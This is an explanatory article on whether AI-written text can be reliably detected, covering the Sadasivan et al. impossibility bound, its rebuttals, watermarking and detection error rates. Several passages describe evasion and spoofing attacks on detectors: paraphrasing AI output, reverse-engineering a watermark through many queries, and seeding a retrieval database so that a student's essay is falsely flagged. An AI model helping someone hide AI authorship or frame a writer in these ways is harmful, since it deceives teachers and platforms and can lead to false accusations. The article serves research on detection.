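# Can AI-generated text be reliably detected? The claim of Sadasivan et al. and the rebuttals

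## The 2023 claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI-text detection means deciding from a finished text whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Researchers were already working on detection when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Detection then became a practical concern for teachers marking essays, sites that publish product reviews, and anyone trying to spot automated accounts. In March 2023, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland argued that the available detectors could not be trusted and that better ones might not help much.

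In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) presented experiments and a theorem. In the experiments, they used a second model to paraphrase a language model's output, and detection rates fell. The theorem limits how well any possible detector can perform, based on the statistical distance between human and machine writing. If language models come to imitate people closely, that distance shrinks and the limit tightens.

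They also tried the reverse attack, which they called spoofing, where a detector is made to label human writing as AI-generated. By the second version of the paper, they had queried a watermarked model a million times to learn, for 181 common English words, which words its hidden pattern favoured, and had built a tool that helps a person write text carrying that pattern. They also attacked a detector that checks text against a database of a model's past outputs. They asked the model to paraphrase 100 human-written passages, which put the paraphrases in the database, and the detector then labelled all 100 originals as AI-generated. A teacher who wanted to frame a student could do the same with the student's essay.

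### The exchange, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, also from Maryland, published the first reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the theorem's inequality but thought the conclusion too pessimistic for practice. They proved that enough samples make detection possible whenever human and machine writing differ at all. For example, one post may give almost no evidence of whether a Twitter account is a bot, but an account has many posts.

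In June 2023 a third group, again mostly at Maryland, defended watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a model's owner puts into its word choices. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) objected to the idea of a single "human" way of writing that a model could converge on. They pointed out that if all people drew their sentences from one distribution, nobody could tell Donald Trump's speech from Barack Obama's. In their view, existing detectors did badly because nobody had a good mathematical description of how machine text differs from human text, and a watermark adds a known difference to test for.

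Sadasivan and colleagues answered both groups in a second version later that month. They wrote that sentences in a document depend on one another, so they do not count as independent evidence, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several versions of an essay just to run a test. They granted that the outputs of existing models might be quite unlike any particular person's writing, but they were concerned about someone who tries to evade detection with tools that improve as language models do.

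In October 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues addressed the point about dependence by extending their result to text whose parts are related, though this requires more text. That same month, members of both replying groups published a survey, *A Survey on the Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). Ghosal and colleagues conceded that extra samples are easy to get from a chatbot or a Twitter bot and left open whether detection can improve without them. They also acknowledged that, in the worst case, the essays of a whole class may closely follow the distribution of machine-written ones.

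Both sides then published final versions. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) presented the "possibilities" paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a position paper, *Position: On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) published the original paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They kept the question as their title but added a subtitle that presents the work as a stress test of detectors.

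The new subtitle matters because the wording of the claim had changed considerably in two years. In March 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues announced a "theoretical impossibility result". They wrote that, for a sufficiently advanced model, even the best detector could do only "marginally better than a random classifier". The June 2023 version keeps both phrases, but in it they also concede that detection need not become as bad as random guessing. In a later revision they title the theory section "Hardness of Reliable AI Text Detection" and call the theorem "not a surprising result". They also state explicitly that the argument assumes more advanced models come closer to human writing.

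By 2025 the abstract no longer contained the word "impossibility". Sadasivan and colleagues now said that existing detectors were effective in their own settings, reported "varying sensitivities" to attack, and offered the theory as insight into "fundamental challenges". The inequality never changed, but they retreated from their 2023 interpretation of it. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that detection is impossible is relying on that earlier interpretation.

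On the other side, Chakraborty and colleagues also qualified their claim. They began by saying that detection is "almost always" possible. They ended by saying that it is "consistently feasible" unless human and machine text are indistinguishable everywhere, but that it gets harder as machine text nears human quality and requires "adequate text data".

### Four kinds of detector

In all of these papers, a detector is a procedure that scores a text and classifies it as AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ in how they compute the score.

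A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled examples of human and AI text. The one that appears most often in this dispute is OpenAI's detector for its 2019 model GPT-2. Trained detectors may do poorly on models or kinds of writing missing from their training examples.

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It measures how probable the text is under a language model. The best-known one, DetectGPT, makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and compares their probabilities with the original's. Nearly any small change tends to make machine text less probable, but this is less true of human text.

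A retrieval detector compares the text with a database of everything a particular model has produced. It can match a paraphrase to the original by its meaning. The drawback is privacy, since the company has to keep its users' outputs.

A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the model's owner planted during generation. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and others proposed in January 2023, a random number generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" before each new token. The preceding token seeds the generator, so the division changes constantly, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The model then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before choosing as usual. Where several words would do about equally well, it is more likely to choose a green one, and where only one word fits, the bonus rarely changes the choice, so readers don't notice the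 watermark.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made a quarter of the vocabulary green in most of their June 2023 experiments, so a person who writes 200 tokens without knowing the lists will use about 50 green ones by chance. A count of 75 is just over four standard deviations above that, and an excess that large happens by chance only about three times in 100,000.

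Trained and zero-shot detectors can analyze any text after it is written. Retrieval and watermarking work only if the model's owner has taken part, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues regard them as much more robust for that reason. This dependence is also their main weakness outside the laboratory, because someone who runs an open model on their own machine can leave both out.

### Error rates and overlap

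Detectors make two kinds of mistake, which researchers measure separately. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly calls AI-generated. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly calls AI-generated. Lowering the score threshold for calling a text AI-generated raises both rates.

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores texts from 1 to 4, and the score captures every difference between human and AI-generated writing.

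| Score | Human texts with this score | AI texts with this score | FPR if the detector flags this score and above | TPR if the detector flags this score and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of texts. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. Here the difference is largest for texts scoring 3 or 4, which make up 70% of AI writing and 30% of human writing, so the TV is 0.4.

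The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts limits how accurate any detector can be. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the standard formula: when human and AI texts are equally common, the smallest possible average error is half of (1 − TV). For the invented detector, that minimum is 30%, which it reaches by flagging scores of 3 and 4. Using more text per decision can lower the minimum because it changes the distributions being compared, but a better algorithm cannot, because the remaining errors come from texts that both sources produce.

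AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector ranks every AI text above every human one. AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text outscores a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. The invented detector has an AUROC of 0.75.

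A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still catch few AI texts when false accusations must be rare. Suppose a school will tolerate only one false accusation per hundred honest essays. No threshold in the table is that strict, so the detector, whose AUROC is 0.75, would have to flag a random tenth of the texts scoring 4. It would then catch 4% of the AI texts. This figure, the TPR at 1% FPR, is often more useful than the AUROC.

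### What "reliably" has to mean

Whether AI-generated text can be reliably detected depends on how many errors are acceptable. For plagiarism, Sadasivan and colleagues suggest an FPR below 1% and a TPR above 90%. The gap between TPR and FPR can never exceed the TV, so this standard requires a TV of at least 0.89. The invented detector's 0.4 is far below that. Such a high standard seems reasonable when a flag can lead to a disciplinary hearing, but a platform that only ranks accounts for human review could accept a much lower one.

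An average error rate can also hide which writers are misjudged most often. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and others ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays by non-native speakers. The average FPR was 61.3%. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate dropped to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged fewer essays once AI had actually been involved. A later study of graduate-admission test essays, using detectors built for that setting, found that they separated human from AI-generated essays almost perfectly, with no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. An error rate therefore describes a detector on a particular population of texts and may not carry over to another.

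The label "AI-generated" is also ambiguous. The theorem and the first reply to it treat each text as written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Schnell lists writers whose texts fit neither category, such as one who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and another who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. The FPR and TPR for such texts are undefined until someone decides which of them count as AI-generated.

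Even with a clear label and known error rates, a teacher can't judge how far to believe a flag without knowing how common AI-written essays are. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones, applied to 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If half of the essays were AI-written, 95% of its flags would be correct.

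Under the stricter plagiarism standard of 90% TPR and 1% FPR, the same 10,000 essays yield 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so an accused student is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report some of their watermark results at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, there would be about one false flag in every ten such batches of essays.

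## The total-variation bound and its assumption that models approach human writing

Sadasivan et al. derive their theorem from the fact that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between AI and human text. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the difference between its two rates cannot be larger.

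### Deriving the bound

In symbols, TPR − FPR ≤ TV at every threshold. A rate cannot exceed 1 either, which gives

TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1).

On a plot of TPR against FPR, this limit is a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 (where the FPR equals 1 − TV), and then runs flat. No detector's curve can rise above it, so no detector's AUROC can exceed the area underneath. The sloping part contributes (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) and the flat part contributes TV. Together they give

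AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The same area is the unit square minus a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV.

A TV of 0.1 therefore allows an AUROC of at most 0.595, and a TV of 0.2 allows at most 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. For accusations of plagiarism, the limit at a single threshold matters more. With a TV of 0.2, a detector held to a 1% FPR catches at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89.

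The proof holds for any two distributions, not only distributions of text, and for any detector, even one with unlimited data and computing power. But calculating the bound requires knowing the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions, and when the TV is near 1, the bound allows almost perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the TV can be this high for a watermarked model.

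### How close the best detector gets to the ceiling

The best possible detector scores each text by its likelihood ratio, which is the text's probability under the AI source divided by its probability under the human source. If it flags every text with a ratio above 1, its TPR exceeds its FPR by exactly the TV, so its curve touches the ceiling at that point. Elsewhere the curve may fall below the ceiling, but it never falls below the straight lines joining that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), because a detector can choose at random between two thresholds. The area under those lines is (1 + TV)/2.

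The best detector's AUROC therefore lies between (1 + TV)/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. The invented detector in the earlier table had a TV of 0.4, which gives a range of 0.70 to 0.82, and its AUROC of 0.75 falls within that range.

The best detector's position in this range depends on the shapes of the distributions. The table below covers two bell curves of equal width, shifted apart until their TV equals the value in the first column.

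| TV | Lowest AUROC the best detector can have | AUROC for shifted bell curves | Ceiling on AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR for shifted bell curves | Ceiling on TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.595 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.875 | 16% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.945 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 81% | 90% |

The AUROC columns are fairly close to each other, but the TPR columns are not. At a TV of 0.1 and an FPR of 1%, the ceiling on TPR is 11%, while the best detector for the bell curves catches 2% of AI texts. Even a TV of 0.89 does not guarantee the 90% TPR that the plagiarism standard requires.

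A detector can reach the ceiling at every threshold only if human and model text differ in an unusual way, and Sadasivan and colleagues construct such a case. Their hypothetical model devotes a share of its output, equal to the TV, to texts that no human would write. It never produces the most probable human texts, and it matches human probabilities exactly for all the others. A detector can then catch the first share without flagging any human text, but can only guess about the rest. They say they can build such a model for any human distribution, although the construction assumes that there are texts no human would write.

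Sadasivan et al. concede in the June 2023 version that the bound need not be tight for every pair of distributions, giving two shifted bell curves as the example. The 2025 appendix omits that sentence. Chakraborty et al. make the stronger claim that a likelihood-ratio detector attains the bound for any pair, and present this as a reason for optimism about detection.

Their proof does not establish that a detector can attain the AUROC bound. It rests on Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that the smallest possible sum of the FPR and the share of missed AI texts is 1 − TV. The lemma concerns a single division of texts into flagged and passed, so it shows that the best detector reaches the ceiling at one threshold. To attain the AUROC bound, the detector would have to stay on the ceiling along the whole curve. For the shifted bell curves, it reaches the ceiling only at the threshold midway between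 the peaks, apart from the trivial case of flagging everything.

When Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how many samples a detector needs, they mistakenly treat the upper bound on AUROC as the best detector's actual AUROC. Their main result still holds, because using the lower bound, (1 + TV)/2, instead less than doubles the required number of samples. The gap between the two bounds does slightly weaken the case for detection, though, because the best detector may do worse than the upper bound.

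### The assumption that better models have a smaller TV

The theorem implies that detection will get harder only if the TV between human and AI text shrinks as language models improve. A plausible reason to expect this is that a model in its first stage of training learns to predict the next token of human-written text, and the better it does so, the closer its probabilities come to those of that text.

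Sadasivan and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI's older models. They used a classifier to estimate the TV between human text from WebText, a collection of web pages, and the output of GPT-2 models of different sizes, in passages of 25 to 100 tokens. The estimates were lower for larger models. They found broadly the same pattern in the GPT-3 series, except for Babbage, one of its smaller models.

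In the later version they report two other experiments. In the first, they generated text in a toy language from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current state, and trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to imitate it. Larger networks came closer to the source across several vocabulary sizes and text lengths. In the second, they projected GPT-2 text onto a five-symbol alphabet, which made the distributions small enough to compare directly. The TV again fell with model size.

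The classifier estimates are only lower bounds on the TV, as Garland (2026) explains in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Since the smallest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, 70% accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI texts implies a TV of at least 0.4. The TV could still be 0.9 or higher, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. When the estimate is lower for a larger model, that model's text may be closer to human writing, or the classifier may have had more trouble detecting the differences.

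The five-symbol projection also gives only a lower bound on TV, in this case because it maps many distinct texts to the same sequence of symbols. If the model overuses one of those texts and underuses another, the differences cancel. Projection can therefore hide a difference between two sources but never create one. To show that detection must fail, Sadasivan and colleagues would need an upper bound.

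The toy language largely avoids this problem because its true probabilities are known. But results on it mainly show that a bigger network fits a simple source better, which falls well short of showing that a language model's essays become more like a student's.

The classifier estimates also stop at 100 tokens, and TV can only stay the same or grow as the detector sees more of the same text. Given these limits, the experiments support the premise only modestly. They show a consistent direction of change in small, early models but do not establish how small the TV is for text of a useful length.

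### Chat tuning and sampling

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in these estimates were not tuned for chat. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. This training may make its output less like ordinary human writing. The method of choosing tokens can have a similar effect. For example, no human writer always picks the most probable next token, as a greedy sampler does.

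Sadasivan and colleagues grant this for most existing models and base their argument on people who want to avoid detection, citing services such as Undetectable AI and StealthGPT. They also argue that any detector that relies on assumptions about how a model was trained or sampled may fail against someone who deliberately violates them.

This is a good argument about evasion, but it narrows the claim. If progress alone made models write like people, even a chatbot's answer that a student pasted in unchanged would become harder to detect. On the revised account, detection gets harder when someone tries to hide the source. An ordinary chatbot could become far more capable and still keep a recognisable style, in which case the theorem would allow a detector to work well. Only measurements on recent models can settle whether that has happened.

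### When there is no single human distribution

Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that people do not share one way of writing. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any pair of distributions. The human source can be one person or a group, and the AI source can be a model trained to imitate them. That answer defends the theorem, but the premise that total variation shrinks then needs separate support for each pair.

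The TV can depend heavily on which human writing the model is compared with. Suppose one writer always uses British spelling, another always uses American spelling, and a model picks one at random for each essay. If they are otherwise alike, the TV between the model's essays and the two writers' pooled essays is 0, but the TV between the model's essays and either writer's alone is 0.5. A model may therefore closely resemble a population without closely resembling any of its members, and a detector that has samples of a suspect's earlier writing may succeed where a general one fails.

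Most detectors have no such samples. Schnell describes their task as comparing two families of distributions, one for the many kinds of human writer and one for the many models, prompts and settings. A general-purpose detector has to work for every pair it may encounter, and success in separating one group of writers from one model is little evidence that it can separate other pairs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited human diversity against the impossibility claim, but that diversity also makes detection harder.

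Garland considers a university that receives one essay from each student and does not know how that student normally writes. The inequality behind the original theorem applies to each student separately, so a student's false positive rate is at least the detector's true positive rate minus the total variation distance between that student's writing and AI text.

- Suppose 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of AI output, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. Its FPR for those students is at least 75%, so its average over all students is at least 7.5%. Among 10,000 honest essays, that means at least 750 false accusations.
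- If the university insists that no student face an FPR above 1%, the student nearest to AI output sets the limit. When that student's TV is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.
- The same inequality holds for a group's pooled essays. If these are at a TV of 0.3 from AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least half of the group's honest ones, on average.

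The problem can arise even if models don't improve, as long as some honest students write like current models. Garland attributes it to the diversity of the student body, but diversity matters only if some students write this way, and nobody has measured how many do. Garland says the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrative.

Garland also argues that values in this region are plausible, but the argument is weak. Early detectors had a high false positive rate on essays by non-native speakers, and Garland infers from this that the writing of 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities may overlap with AI output. A poor detector could have made the same errors without any such overlap. The near-perfect results in the graduate-admission study suggest that some of those errors were avoidable.

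For the TV of individual students, Garland cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages from Sadasivan and colleagues, but the second version of their paper reports estimates for 25 to 100 tokens. Garland then treats the TV for pooled human writing as an upper limit for the students closest to AI. This fails because the pooled TV can be 0 while every individual's TV is 0.5, as in the spelling example. Garland's own appendix contains the general inequality that a pooled TV never exceeds the average TV of its members.

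The three results are sound, and they lead to a practical test that doesn't require estimating total variation. A university can run a detector on essays it knows humans wrote and record the false positive rate for each group of students and each kind of assignment. Garland expects a 500-word summary of an assigned article to cause more false flags than a personal reflection, because the task leaves both students and models less room to differ. Collecting several pieces of writing from each student would also help, because it would replace an unknown human distribution with a partly known one.

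### Pseudorandom generation

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also raised a more technical objection. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a pseudorandom number generator picks one. The generator is a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same text. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion different texts per prompt, a tiny fraction of the passages a person might write in reply. A person is extremely unlikely to write one of them by chance, so the true TV is almost 1, and so is the theorem's ceiling.

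Sadasivan and colleagues agree about the TV but deny that a detector can use it. To recognise the model's possible outputs, a detector without the seed would have to search through the seeds or find a flaw in the generator. They therefore define a computational TV, which counts only differences that an efficient (polynomial-time) test can find.

Let ε be the largest difference that any efficient test can find between the model's pseudorandom output and the output it would give with true randomness. The computational TV between human text and the pseudorandom output is then at most TV + ε, where TV is the distance for the truly random version. Putting this into the original proof gives

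AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε

for every efficient detector. With a cryptographic generator, ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of the seed's length, so for a long seed it is negligible.

The reply works under those conditions. It would not cover a model that uses a short seed if the investigator has the model and the prompt and can try every seed. Someone trying to evade detection can prevent that search by choosing a long random seed.

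The argument also does not cover watermarking, because it assumes that a detector lacks the key to the pseudorandom lists, and a watermark detector has it. For watermarked text, Sadasivan and colleagues instead apply their theorem to paraphrasing. Suppose a person and a paraphrasing model each rewrite the same watermarked passage. The probability that the detector flags the model's version can exceed the probability that it flags the person's by at most the total variation between the two kinds of rewriting. If the paraphraser writes very much as a person would, the detector must either miss many of its outputs or flag many human rewrites. This inequality also holds, but how much it limits detection depends on how closely real paraphrasers match people.

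## The reply that more text restores detection

The single-text bound doesn't cover a detector with many texts from the same source, which Chakraborty and colleagues reply is often the case. Suppose an account has published n posts, all written by a person or all by a model, and the posts are independent samples from that source. The limit on detection then depends on the total variation (TV) distance between sets of n human posts and sets of n AI posts. If the TV between single posts, δ, is above 0, the n-post TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

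### The counting proof

By the definition of TV, there is a set of possible posts for which the probability that a post falls in the set is δ higher for the model than for a person. A detector can count the account's posts in this set and flag the account if the count is at or above the midpoint between the counts expected from a person and from the model.

For example, suppose 30% of human posts and 40% of AI posts belong to the set, so δ is 0.1. In 580 posts, a person would produce 174 of them on average and the model 232, so the detector flags a count of 203 or more. It makes a mistake only if the share of such posts strays from its expected value by at least δ/2. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of this to exp(−nδ²/2) for either source. Subtracting both error probabilities from 1 gives

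n-sample TV ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2).

With δ = 0.1, about 580 posts therefore guarantee an n-sample TV of 0.89, the minimum needed to catch 90% of AI accounts at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). About 670 posts and a slightly higher cut-off guarantee the two rates themselves. With δ = 0.01, the same TV guarantee takes about 58,000 posts, because a tenfold smaller difference requires a hundred times as many samples.

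The proof shows that a good detector exists, but a developer still has to build it. As Garland points out, the result assumes both distributions are known. In practice, the developer has to learn from examples which posts a model overproduces, and can't calculate how many posts are needed without knowing δ.

*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) avoids the second problem. The method takes an account's posts one at a time and places imaginary bets that their detector scores will differ from those of human reference texts. The winnings grow if the scores keep differing, and the test stops when the winnings reach a limit set by the acceptable FPR. The tester doesn't have to choose n in advance, and a source whose text differs more from human writing triggers the test sooner. The method still relies on independent posts and suitable human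 reference texts.

### How many samples detection needs

Chakraborty and colleagues state their theorem as n = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε))), where n is the number of samples and ε is the desired AUROC. Ω denotes a lower bound, which would mean that detection always takes at least this order of samples. They prove instead that this many samples are always enough. Garland restates the result with O, which denotes an upper bound.

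The number that detection actually takes depends on how the two sources differ.

| Difference between the sources | Samples for a TV of 0.89 if δ = 0.1 | Samples for a TV of 0.89 if δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes produces texts that no human would write | 21 | 220 |
| Two shifted bell curves | 162 | about 16,300 |
| Guarantee for any pair of sources | about 580 | about 58,000 |

In the first case, a single text that no human could write is enough to identify the source. The detector has to guess only if none of the n samples is such a text, which has probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) proves, for longer texts, that no pair of sources with the same δ can be easier to separate. The number of samples needed can therefore grow as slowly as 1/δ, although for the bell curves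 it grows as 1/δ².

The best detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling used in the proof, but allowing for this changes only the constant in the sufficient number of samples. For an AUROC of 0.95 with δ = 0.1, that number rises from about 370 to about 600.

### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues took 500 news articles from the XSum dataset and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. They had GPT-2 continue each one from its first 50 tokens to produce matching sets of AI passages.

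They compared how often word sequences occurred in the human and AI passages, estimated the total variation distance from those frequencies, and converted it into an AUROC for the best possible detector. The estimated AUROC rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences.

This increase is weak evidence, because the method would produce one even if the sources were identical. Most six-word sequences appear only once in 500 passages, so two batches of human articles would also have few in common. In a more extreme case, two random samples of 1,000 items from a million equally common ones share about one item, so the estimated TV would be about 0.999 even though the true TV is 0. Comparing two halves of the human articles would have shown the size of this effect, but Chakraborty and colleagues report no such comparison.

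In a second experiment, they trained a simple classifier on word counts and gave it two passages from the same source instead of one. Its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. A second independent passage cannot account for all of that gain. If 73% were the best possible AUROC for one passage, the TV would be at most 0.46 for one passage and 0.71 for two, which would limit the two-passage AUROC to just under 96%.

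The single-passage classifier must therefore have been worse than the best possible one, or the paired test was easier for another reason. For instance, 500 passages make more than 100,000 pairs, so each passage can appear in many pairs. Unless the researchers separated training and test passages before pairing them, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual passages.

The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Chakraborty and colleagues ran existing detectors, including OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors and ZeroGPT, on passages of increasing length. AUROC rose from about 50% to 90%. Automated paraphrasing reduced the performance of OpenAI's larger detector by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages. These results support the claim that longer passages are easier to detect in practice, although the theorem assumes independent samples and the sentences of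 a passage are not independent.

They found a similar pattern when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They estimated that a classifier seeing only single words could reach an AUROC of at most 58.5%, while simple classifiers that saw whole reviews exceeded 80%. This result supports the general principle that more text helps with many kinds of classification, but it adds no evidence about AI writing in particular.

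### Correlated sentences, single essays and mixed accounts

Sadasivan and colleagues objected to counting correlated sentences as independent samples because a detector that misjudges one sentence will probably misjudge others in the same text. They also pointed to the student who submits only one essay and to bot operators, who can mix AI posts with human ones.

The effect of correlation depends on whether it fades with distance. A sentence may be closely related to the previous one but only weakly related to one ten pages later. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) models this by treating n dependent tokens as equivalent to a fixed fraction of n independent ones. If the fraction is a tenth, a detector needs ten times as much text, but it can still reach any accuracy with enough text.

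A person's writing habits do not fade in this way. In the earlier example, 30% of all human posts belong to the set that the detector counts, but one person's share might be 40%, the same as the model's. The detector would then flag this person as often as it flags the model, and more posts would make a false accusation more likely. More text helps this person only if the detector also uses another feature on which they differ from the model.

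A watermark largely avoids this problem. Its detector counts tokens from a green list that keeps changing, so a writer's habits rarely produce a lasting excess of green tokens. This is why Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect their watermark after people had paraphrased the text, given about 800 tokens on average.

The single-essay objection is hard for a teacher to get around. If the whole essay is one sample, n is 1 and the theorem adds nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues also allow n to be the number of sentences, but an essay might have only 25. Even if the sentences were independent, the theorem would guarantee a TV of 0.89 only if δ for a single sentence were about 0.48. A teacher could compare several essays from the same term, but the student may have used AI for only one of them.

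Mixing human and AI posts increases the number of posts needed for detection without necessarily preventing it. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the number needed when a share α of the machine text resembles human writing. The main term grows as 1/((1 − α)²δ²). If half of a bot's posts are human, the number needed for the general guarantee at δ = 0.1 rises from about 580 to about 2,300. If the AI posts include ones that no human would write, the number only doubles, from 21 to 42.

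Wu and colleagues apply the bound to text written entirely by a model, because some of its sentences, such as "Thank you for your letter", also occur in human writing. For such text, the correction is redundant, because δ already counts shared sentences as overlap. If an account mixes in human posts, the correction reflects an added difficulty in detection.

### The extension to dependent text

Chakraborty and colleagues answered the objection about correlated sentences with a second theorem. They divide a text into independent blocks, such as passages on different topics, and let the samples within a block depend on one another. A parameter ρ sets how strong this dependence is. The expected value of the next sample is ρ times the average of the earlier ones plus (1 − ρ) times its usual expected value.

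For each block, multiply ρ by one less than the number of samples in it, and let D be the sum over all blocks. The theorem gives the number of samples, again up to a constant, as

(1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)) + D/δ + √((D/δ³) log(1/(1 − ε))).

When ρ is 0, only the first term remains, and it matches the original theorem. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is possible for any δ above 0. Their proof does not support this, because D also grows as the text gets longer.

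The inequality they use applies only when D/n is below δ/2. If the whole text is a single dependent block, D/n is almost equal to ρ, so ρ must stay below about δ/2. With δ = 0.1, this allows only very weak dependence, and the cost rises steeply before the limit:

- At ρ = 0, the proof guarantees a TV of 0.89 with about 720 samples. This is more than 580 because the inequality for dependent samples is looser.
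- At ρ = 0.025, it takes about 2,900 samples.
- At ρ = 0.04, it takes about 18,000.
- At ρ = 0.05, the proof gives no guarantee at any length.

Detection may still be possible when samples depend more strongly on each other. If the dependence rule applies to the counted share of samples, that share still tends back towards its usual value whenever ρ is below 1, so more text should help, though more slowly. At ρ = 1, every later sample falls inside or outside the set just as the first did, so counting more samples doesn't help.

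Independent blocks are more useful than the theorem implies. A detector can treat each block as one sample with a TV of at least δ, so about 580 blocks are enough for δ = 0.1, however strong the dependence within them. But an essay on one subject may not contain even two independent blocks. Chakraborty and colleagues do not measure ρ in real text, so a teacher cannot use their second theorem to work out how long an essay must be.

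### Why both theorems can be true

Schnell writes that "there is no contradiction" between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as human and AI distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much more evidence a detector can gather from the remaining difference. Both apply the same inequality, but to different amounts of text. With δ = 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 on one post, but the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.945 on 580 independent posts.

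The practical disagreement is about how small δ will become and how many samples a detector can get. If better models halve δ, the general guarantee requires four times as many samples. That might be feasible for a platform with thousands of posts from an account, but not for a teacher with one essay.

Schnell adds that, without further assumptions, the best detector's error does not necessarily approach zero as a text gets longer. For example, if a model's writing differed from human writing only in the opening sentence, a whole chapter would be no easier to classify than that sentence.

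### Testing one text against a known model

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a more recent test of whether a particular model wrote a text. Its guarantee applies to a single text and does not assume that the tokens are independent. The test calculates each token's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the token a lower probability based on the prompt and all earlier tokens. It then subtracts the average surprisal of the tokens the model would generate at that point.

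If the model wrote the text, this difference has an expected value of zero at every token, whatever came before, so its average over the text settles near zero even though the tokens depend on one another. The test attributes the text to the model if the average is within a chosen tolerance of zero. Radvand and colleagues prove upper bounds on both the miss rate and the FPR that fall exponentially as the text gets longer.

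The tester must know the model's next-token probabilities or estimate them by repeatedly sampling its output. In experiments by Radvand and colleagues, 1,000 samples per position worked almost as well as the exact probabilities in most settings. The tester does not need to know the human distribution, but the limit on false positives covers only sources that differ from the model by a minimum amount in average surprise. It does not cover a person or paraphraser who falls within that margin. The test also classifies text from any other model as "not this model", so a negative result does not mean that a person wrote the text.

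The proven limits on error rates are weak at essay length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1 natural-log unit per token, the theorem needs about 23,000 tokens of text to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%. Radvand and colleagues report strong experimental results on texts of practical length, so the true error rates are probably much lower than these limits. The evidence that the method works on an ordinary essay therefore comes from those experiments.

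## Paraphrasing experiments and how detectors have fared since

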